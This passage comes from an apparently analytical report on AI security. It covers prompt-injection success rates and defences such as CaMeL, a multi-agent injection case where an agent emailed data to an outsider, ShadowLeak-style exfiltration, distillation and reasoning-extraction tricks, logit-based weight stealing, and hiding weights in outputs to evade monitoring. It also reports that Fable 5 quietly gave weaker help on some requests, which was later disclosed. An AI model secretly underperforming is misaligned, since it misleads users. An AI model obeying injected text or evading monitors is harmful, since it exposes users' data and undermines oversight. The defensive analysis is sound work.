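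Segal's argument fits the published sequence of events, but Binance's account does not make clear what the tool did. The attackers may not have needed prompt injection, because they controlled the computer of an employee who could use the tool. In that case, a filter for injected text would not have stopped them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool had more access than it needed.

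### How often attacks succeed in 2026

The security company Gray Swan held a public contest to see how often people could hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

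Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. But an attacker can send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63 percent of the time. Contestants also weren't running out of ideas, since their successes kept rising in step with their attempts.

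Three other studies report very different rates. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested the software that connects DeepSeek's models to tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on teams of agents, and *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compared five kinds of attack on single agents.

| Test | Target | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
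| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 0.5–8.5% |
| *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* | DeepSeek's agent software | 5.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| *Will the User Ever Know?* | Qwen3-235B, strongest attack | 55.4% |

Newer models usually do better. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect weak attacks in the test, since stronger ones have beaten every leading model that researchers have attacked on a large scale. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August, according to *Beam Model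 Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower rate of successful attacks in a later round wouldn't by itself show that models had improved.

### Removing a condition or guarding the exit

Removing one of the three conditions is the surest defence, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting an attacker. The health ministry could let one assistant search the web without access to its databases, and another read the databases without access to the web or outside email. When Amazon's Q for Business assistant proved vulnerable, Amazon stopped it from displaying links, which removed one way for data to get out.

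If the assistant must send things out, its operator can restrict where it sends them. EchoLeak shows that the operator also has to check what each approved service will forward. Approving a whole channel, such as email, is too permissive because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an injected instruction can make the assistant send data in a plausible email. The ministry should therefore approve individual recipients and complete web addresses, and not let the model add anything to an address. Reddy and Gujral expect strict lists of approved destinations to block the automatic part of an attack like EchoLeak, but they didn't test this.

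Separate credentials for each action limit the damage from a hijacking. An assistant that summarises email needs a credential for reading the mailbox, but not for sending. If a task needs both, a small program that checks the recipient can hold the sending credential. This is least privilege applied to single actions, and it would have made the credential on the Binance engineer's computer less useful. The benefit depends on how finely the operator divides permissions, so no single success rate describes it.

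Human approval works best before the data leaves, and the person approving must see the exact recipient and content. Checking the assistant's answer afterwards is much weaker. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, the strongest attack on Qwen3-235B succeeded 55 percent of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases the answer showed no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues add that records of an agent's actions are often too long for people to check effectively. Approval in advance, like approval by a second employee, suits rare actions better than routine ones.

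Filters for injected text help, but they aren't enough on their own. In the same test, a detector cut the strongest attack's success rate from 55.4 to 12.4 percent. Putting markers around outside text did not lower the rate, which was 56.3 percent with markers alone. A filter is worth having against criminals who send the same email to thousands of companies, but a hostile state can keep rewriting its message until a version gets through.

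### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions, because that text may contain an attack. For example, if a civil servant asks an assistant to email a colleague a summary of a hospital report, the model that chooses the actions does not read the report.

1. A planning model sees the request but not the report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and emails the summary to Anna.
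2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and writes the summary.
3. The software running the program labels each piece of data with its origin. Before each action it checks the operator's rules, such as one that lets patient details go only to people with permission to read them.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to email a copy to a stranger, the program won't send it, because it has no such step. The hidden text could still distort the summary or affect which of several planned steps the program takes.

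Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when agents work in teams, even if each agent uses CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The instruction ended up in the summary, which the coordinator pasted into its request to a messaging agent. That agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data.

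The researchers ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true attack success rate for a model could still be as high as 0.4 percent. The researchers switched off the rules about where data may go, so the test shows that the design stops attackers from adding actions, but not how well it keeps private data out of an email the user requested.

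*CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses a weakness in those rules, which cover only one moment at a time. It adds temporal logic, a formal way to write rules about the order of events. With such a rule, an operator could forbid an agent from sending outside email after it has opened a patient's file.

Shim and colleagues show that an agent can also leak without any prompt injection. In one of their attacks, an outsider shares a page of true and false records about a person and asks the agent to tidy it. The outsider can then tell which records are true from the ones the agent declines to delete. Their three new attacks extracted 44 to 76 percent of the private items from an agent whose instructions required it to check identity and consent. The agent often didn't begin these checks because it didn't recognise that anyone was asking for information.

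FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, labels records by owner and inspects everything the agent tries to write or share. It cut the leak rate from 52.2 to 0.5 percent against one attack and kept it at or below 3.3 percent across eight attacks. It still relies on a language model to check whether a text reveals a protected record, though that model isn't given the attacker's conversation. FlowSeal isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so it would complement CaMeL.

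### What strict limits cost

The main objection to these limits is that an agent is useful largely because it can read something unexpected and act on it. CaMeL's planner must write its program before it sees the data, so it does badly on requests such as "do whatever this email asks". The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks. It reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share for those two by less than one further point. FlowSeal seems to reduce completion less, with 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks completed, compared with 75.9 percent for the best competing defence.

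In these tests, the strongest models lost the fewest tasks under CaMeL but also gained the least security. Fable 5's attack success rate fell from 1.5 percent to zero, and GPT-5.5's was already zero. That gain would not justify losing about 13 tasks in every 100 for an assistant that books meeting rooms. The loss is more reasonable for one that reads patient records and strangers' emails, because an attacker can try repeatedly and one success may expose thousands of people. The ministry can reserve the strictest designs for assistants that meet all three conditions and place fewer restrictions on the others.

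### Tools that pass data abroad

A tool can send data to another country while working as its maker intended. A translation plug-in from an Irish company might forward every paragraph to a language service in Singapore, and a ministry using it would see only the translation. Each company in the chain has its own retention rules and answers to its own government.

The customer's records may not show such a transfer. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the customer's browser or network logs, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. The flaw was fixed that August, but a legitimate tool that runs on the provider's servers can be just as hard for a customer to see.

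The ministry should list these onward transfers from the assistant's actual tool settings, since contracts may omit plug-ins that staff have added. For each tool, it should record what data the tool sends, who receives it, who gets it next, and where each company and its servers are located. The entries below are invented.

| Tool | What it sends | First recipient | Next recipient | Countries to check |
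|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search terms | American search company | Websites that the assistant opens | US; each website's country |
| Translation | Whole paragraphs | Irish software company | Language service in Singapore | Ireland; Singapore |
| Scheduling | Names, times, subjects | German software company | American cloud company | Germany; US |
| Document search | Questions and matching passages | The ministry's own server | None | The ministry's own |

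The translation tool needs attention first because it sends the most text and the ministry has no contract with the company in Singapore. The ministry could run a translation model on its own server or block the tool for confidential documents.

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf needs the customer's permission to use subcontractors, so the ministry can insist on a list of them. Operators of websites and search engines usually handle data for their own purposes and don't have to give the ministry such a list. The ministry should assume that they may keep or share whatever the assistant sends them.

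The ministry can check part of the list by putting a different made-up web address in a test document for each tool. If someone visits one of the addresses, the text has reached them, and their network address may suggest their company and country. A lack of visits proves little, because a company can store text without opening its links. Routing every tool request through the ministry's own server would give it a reliable record of the first recipients, but it would still depend on the tool's operator to disclose which companies receive the text after that.

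## Checking who uses the model and detecting attempts to copy it

A rival can copy part of what a model does by paying for an account, saving the answers and training another model on them. The provider's servers work as intended while this happens, so the controls in the earlier sections would not stop it. The provider has to decide who may open an account and notice when someone is collecting answers for training.

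### What a provider can check

Each of the usual checks establishes something fairly narrow.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country the connection seems to come from | Where the person is, if they use a VPN or a rented server; their nationality |
| Phone number and payment card | That someone controls both, and which countries issued them | Who is really paying, since people sell and lend both |
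| Identity document with a live photo | One person's name and one nationality on the day of the check | A second nationality; who uses the account later |
| Company registration | That the company exists, and its listed directors and owners | Owners hidden behind other companies |
| Usage limit | How much one account can take | Everything about identity |

Blocking users by network address is the easiest check, but it wrongly stops a French journalist visiting Shanghai and admits a Shanghai company that rents a server in Paris. Documents are better evidence, but they only identify whoever opened the account, who may not be the person using it. The people who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April relied partly on a contractor's legitimate access, which no check at sign-up would have prevented.

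Ownership is harder to establish than location. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. Suppose a Singapore firm applies for access. A Cayman Islands company owns 60 percent of it, and a Beijing company owns 60 percent of the Cayman company. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company only 36 percent of the Singapore firm, but it controls the firm because it can outvote the other owners at each step. A provider has to trace who controls each company, but the Singapore register may show only the Cayman company.

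Stricter checks also leave the provider holding more personal data that could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a support contractor. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the result of a check and deleting the photo of the document.

Usage limits can still let one account take a great deal. In October 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis tested two identical Claude subscriptions costing $200 a month. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Claude偷砍额度被抓包！AI会员正在集体变成鬼秤* (2026) reports that one allowed about $11,726 of use a month at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices, or 59 times the fee. Someone who resold all of that use at a tenth of those prices would take in about $1,170 for each $200 subscription.

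### The order to bar every foreigner

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US Commerce Department to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. That night the company switched both models off for everyone, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

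The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5's users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific case and would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

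Anthropic said that the order's scope left it no choice but a complete shutdown. That is believable, because a provider that has never checked its users' nationality can't identify the foreign ones in one evening. Business customers are even harder to check, because several users can share one key. If an American law firm connects its assistant to the provider with a single key, the provider can't distinguish between an American partner, a Canadian associate and a program that runs overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies that they might have to control such indirect use too, including requests that software sends automatically.

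Nationality controls work fairly well in a weapons factory, where the employer checks each person before hiring them, but poorly in a mass-market service. They were also a poor fit for this danger, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as anyone else.

Commerce did not publish the order, so lawyers have had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that act, Commerce can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

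The government has a reasonable case that it holds this kind of power. The act covers activities as well as shipments, and export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The act also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for court review of agencies.

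The objections mostly concern how far the order went. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented, because earlier letters named specific parties and this one covered every foreigner. The reported worry was hacking, which doesn't obviously count as developing weapons of mass destruction. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, since the user gets an answer but never the software. Commerce advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with technical evidence. Others suspected that the order was punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

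The objections to the order's breadth seem stronger than the objections to the power to issue it, but 18 days was too short for a court to settle either. An American provider may have to withdraw a model within hours, so a foreign customer such as the health ministry needs a second model that it has already tested.

### How answers carry ability to a rival

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. A distiller sends the teacher a large collection of prompts, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For each token of an answer, the student assigns a probability *p* to the token that the teacher wrote, and the penalty is −log *p*. If *p* is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise *p*, and at 0.8 the penalty is 0.22. After training on enough worked solutions, the student tends to take similar steps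 on new problems.

The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, whose theft the next section covers. Much of the cost of building a strong model goes into finding out which ways of working through a task succeed, and a good answer from the teacher shows one that did. The student still has to start from a capable base model. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, notes that the result also depends on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has.

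The most valuable material for someone copying a model is the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Providers usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic tested how much summaries protect a model by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, either in full or summarized. According to 许's Chinese financial news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Showing only summaries therefore lowered the student's score by about nine points, but copying was still useful.

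Distillers can also get at the model's reasoning by giving it a flawed argument to correct, or by asking it to grade an answer and explain the marks. Honest users make the same kinds of requests. A schoolteacher, for example, might want essays marked with comments.

### What output probabilities once gave away

Some services used to return text along with the exact probabilities of the most likely alternatives for each token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that these probabilities could reveal part of the model's weights.

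In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a table of weights to give a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and *h* is 1,024, every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 basic lists. When someone collects score lists for many different prompts, the first 1,024 each add something new and all later ones are combinations of those, so the number of lists that add something new is *h*. The collected lists also reveal the table, except that its columns remain mixed together in an unknown way.

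The services displayed only a few probabilities at a time, but they let customers add a bonus to any token's score. An attacker could add a large bonus *B* to an unlikely token *i*, which made its probability appear next to that of a reference token *r*, and then subtract the bonus again. If *z* is a token's original score and *p* its displayed probability, then

*zᵢ* − *zᵣ* = log *pᵢ* − log *pᵣ* − *B*.

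Repeating this for token after token gave the complete list of scores.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the final table of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that extracting the same table from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The table is only one of a model's many layers, so nobody could have run a copy of the model with it alone. The simplest fix is to stop customers from combining bonuses with displayed probabilities. OpenAI and Google both restricted their services after the researchers warned them, which made the services slightly less convenient for honest developers.

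### What American agencies allege

Distillation has no such simple fix, because the answers are what customers pay for.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

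Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers using the technical details attached to their requests. This makes the accusation more credible and also shows how much usage records can reveal about an ordinary customer's staff.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a wider accusation. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The table gives the agencies' claims, and the detail on Z.AI comes from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

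| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning and specialist skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Programming and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and programming for M2 |
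| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Programming and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Written-out reasoning |

Many of the requests allegedly passed through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that sell access to American models at a fraction of the official price. A transfer station spreads its clients' requests across many accounts and hides the requests' origin. If a provider blocks one route, the station's software switches to another. Anthropic found one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned such accounts, others replaced them within hours, as Just Security also reports.

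A small business that uses a transfer station to save money breaks the provider's rules and also exposes its prompts to the station's operator, because the station is a gateway.

### How far to believe the advisory

The agencies had access to intelligence that outsiders lack, and Anthropic's account supports the general picture, but some of the details are weaker. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in September and August 2025. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights under a licence that permits this kind of reuse. These may be drafting errors, but they suggest nobody checked the lists very carefully.

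The published counts only partly support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development. DeepSeek has said that it fine-tuned R1, its reasoning model, on about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would usefully add to a set that size, but they could not replace the trillions of tokens used to train the underlying model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a much larger contribution. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

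China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, though web pages in its training data might have contained some. Both statements came before the September advisory, so they don't address its details.

A more general objection is that everyone distils. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that developers commonly distil other AI systems in legitimate work, and that American AI companies face lawsuits over training on other people's writing and art without permission. Anthropic and the agencies both accept that the technique is ordinary, but they object to the use of false accounts, the evasion of regional blocks and the breaking of terms of service. Those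 are the best-supported parts of the accusation, and a provider can act on them without deciding whether learning from a competitor's answers is wrong in itself.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, CyberScoop reports. The model had been publicly available for only about three days before the shutdown, so if the date is right, whoever collected its outputs worked very quickly.

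### Setting the alarm

The agencies recommend that providers look for accounts that use far more than they pay for, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. Suppose a provider gives an account one point for each of these signs:

- its use, at pay-per-use prices, is worth more than 40 times its fee;
- it reaches its usage limit on its first day;
- more than half its prompts closely resemble prompts from other accounts.

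The accounts below are invented.

| Account | Use divided by fee | First reached its limit | Prompts like other accounts' | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at the merger firm | 3 | Never | 2% | 0 |
| Freelance programmer | 50 | Fifth week | 3% | 1 |
| Student in a class with a shared assignment | 5 | Never | 70% | 1 |
| Hospital team sorting old discharge letters | 45 | First day | 10% | 2 |
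| Account in a simple distillation campaign | 57 | First day | 85% | 3 |
| Account at a transfer station | 35 | Ninth day | 30% | 0 |

With a threshold of three points, the provider catches only the simple campaign. Lowering the threshold to two also catches the hospital team. Lowering it to one also catches the programmer and the student, but still misses the transfer station, because its operator keeps each account below every limit and mixes in ordinary requests. To find the transfer station, the provider would have to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or synchronized requests.

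Now suppose the provider has a million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to campaigns. The catch rates are invented too.

| Points needed | Campaign accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 49,900 | 3% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 4,990 | 19% |
| 3 | 500 | 50 | 91% |

The provider could slow down accounts with one point, ask those with two for proof of identity, and suspend those with three until a member of staff has looked at them. It shouldn't ban everyone with one point, since 97 percent of them would be innocent. Under this system, the hospital team would spend an afternoon on paperwork but keep its account.

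A provider can't compare prompts it has deleted, so it has more reason to verify a customer's identity and ownership before granting zero data retention.

### Restricting the reasoning

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

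Anthropic stops customers from rewriting the earlier part of a conversation around a piece of Claude's reasoning, a method distillers had used to trick the model into revealing that reasoning. The restriction covers new accounts on several models and every account on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Some legitimate developers also edited conversations and have had to change their software. Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. Repeat offenders get tighter usage limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

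The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of honest requests. On a service with 100 million honest requests a day, that could mean up to 100,000 mistakes daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks, so attackers must pay for each attempt. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that an honest customer can therefore pay for a request and receive no answer.

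A cut of 90 percent or more is large, but Anthropic can measure it only among the distillers it detects. Some may have moved to accounts it hasn't found, or settled for collecting only the model's final answers. Anthropic also warns that distillers can switch to competitors with weaker defences.

Competitors may be slow to strengthen those defences, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. In its stock market filing, it estimates that customers who broke any of its rules, including those against distillation, brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

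### Altering answers in secret

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A provider could show less reasoning, take a different but correct route to the answer, or vary the style. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want providers to do this without telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. However, they want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

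Anthropic had recently tried a secret measure for a related purpose. Fable 5's safety document revealed that the model would quietly give less help with requests about developing advanced AI. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the measure visible, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes a visible rule that already applied to suspected distillation, under which Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 and the user was told.

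In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and so affect fewer honest users. The company nevertheless concluded that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives a good reason to doubt that hidden measures stay narrow. The line between building advanced AI and studying its safety is blurry, and Anthropic's filters have a history of false alarms. One user of Fable 5 triggered a different safety filter by asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

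A false alarm does more harm when the provider responds to it secretly. If the provider blocks the hospital team, the team will contact support, but if it quietly weakens the answers, the team may misclassify thousands of discharge letters without any reason to suspect the model. Even visible changes can mislead outsiders. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which Fable 5 scored 22.0 percent overall but 17.6 percent on the tasks that its safeguards passed to Opus 4.8.

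A distiller is unusually well placed to notice altered answers, because it can run the code it receives, send the same question through several accounts and discard answers that look poor. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test answers for signs of countermeasures. An alteration that makes answers worse could therefore harm honest users more than distillers, because honest users check less.

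Laboratory experiments suggest that a student model can learn much less from reworded answers, but there is no public evidence that secretly altering answers has hindered a real copying campaign. Anthropic's reported reduction came from a different measure, restricting access to reasoning. Until a provider publishes such evidence, visible blocks and summarised reasoning for everyone look like the better choice, especially for medical or legal work. A customer can ask the provider to promise in writing never to weaken its answers without saying so.

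### Sharing what each provider sees

A transfer station can split its requests among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google so that none of them sees enough to raise an alarm. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House promised in April to help coordinate this work, but Lawfare found its specific commitments underwhelming. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't settle who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

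Customers have reason to watch these arrangements, because a provider could use them to pass customers' usage records to its competitors and to the American government. Providers can reduce this risk by withholding prompts and sharing only the network addresses, payment details and timing patterns of accounts they have already judged fraudulent.

Providers could exchange scrambled card numbers to see whether the same card appears at several of them, but if they use a standard public formula, anyone who receives the scrambled numbers can recover the originals. A 16-digit card number has a known bank prefix of at least six digits and a final check digit, which leaves at most a billion possibilities for each prefix. An ordinary computer can scramble all of them and find the match. To prevent this, the providers would need to mix in a secret key, or have a neutral organisation make the comparison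 and report only the matches.

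## Keeping the model weights from leaving the servers

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, without the provider's safeguards, whereas a rival who distils it gets only an imitation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicts that theft will become more tempting as providers check customers more strictly and restrict what distillers can collect.

A provider can't isolate model weights while it is using them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that every inference server needs the weights in memory and must also keep sending answers to outside users, often hundreds of gigabytes of them. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers for an accomplice with a customer account to collect. The provider can monitor and limit these answers, but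 it can't stop sending them without closing the service.

### Why size helps the defender

A password fits in one message, but the weights of a large model take a long time to send, and the provider may notice at any point. The basic formula is:

*time to remove the weights = compressed size ÷ rate that escapes notice*

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and an intruder can hide 0.03 bits in each output token without raising an alarm, or about one bit in every 33 tokens. The intruder would need about 270 trillion tokens to steal the weights. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day would take about 270 days to produce that many, and by then the provider may have released a better model. Stealing a 100-byte key, which is 800 bits, would take under 27,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

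The 267-day estimate also depends on accomplices receiving every answer the service sends. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers could control at most 0.2 percent of a service's users before someone became suspicious. If those users received 0.2 percent of the tokens, the theft would take about 365 years.

The theft takes much less time if the provider leaves another route open, such as uploads to outside storage. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could upload the same terabyte in less than two and a quarter hours. Rinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish thefts by speed. A very fast theft ends before people can react, while one that lasts days or weeks gives the security team a chance to intervene. One that lasts months or years may yield an outdated model.

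### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Providers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to work quickly and well. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with short codes, rebuilt approximate weights from the codes, and trained the rebuilt model further. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects where guessing scores about 25 percent.

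| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so the table doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals and did not test the rebuilt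 model's performance.

In the formula, 14-fold compression cuts the time from 267 days to 19. The saving is smaller if the provider has already compressed the model. For example, if the terabyte holds four-bit weights, compressing them to 1.15 bits each cuts the time only to about 77 days.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts under the thief's control and hidden data in a tenth of everything those accounts receive. Their assumptions give these times:

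| What each account receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the provider has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing the text-only version undetected is 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. Compression raises that chance from 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

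These assumptions favour the thief, who can hide data in a tenth of the text, roughly a hundred times the 0.03 hidden bits per token used above, and faces the same chance of detection however much is sent. Even so, the table gives a provider good reason to keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and to produce speech and video on separate machines that don't hold the model's weights. Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of separation.

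They had less success changing the weights themselves. Extra training to make a model harder to compress increased the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. They also tried a hidden watermark that records when and where the provider made a copy. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark could show investigators which data centre to search after a theft, but it can't prevent one.

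### Checking answers on a second machine

The defender can use inference verification to reduce the other half of the formula, the rate at which data can leave undetected. A second machine recomputes the model's answers and flags those the model was very unlikely to produce.

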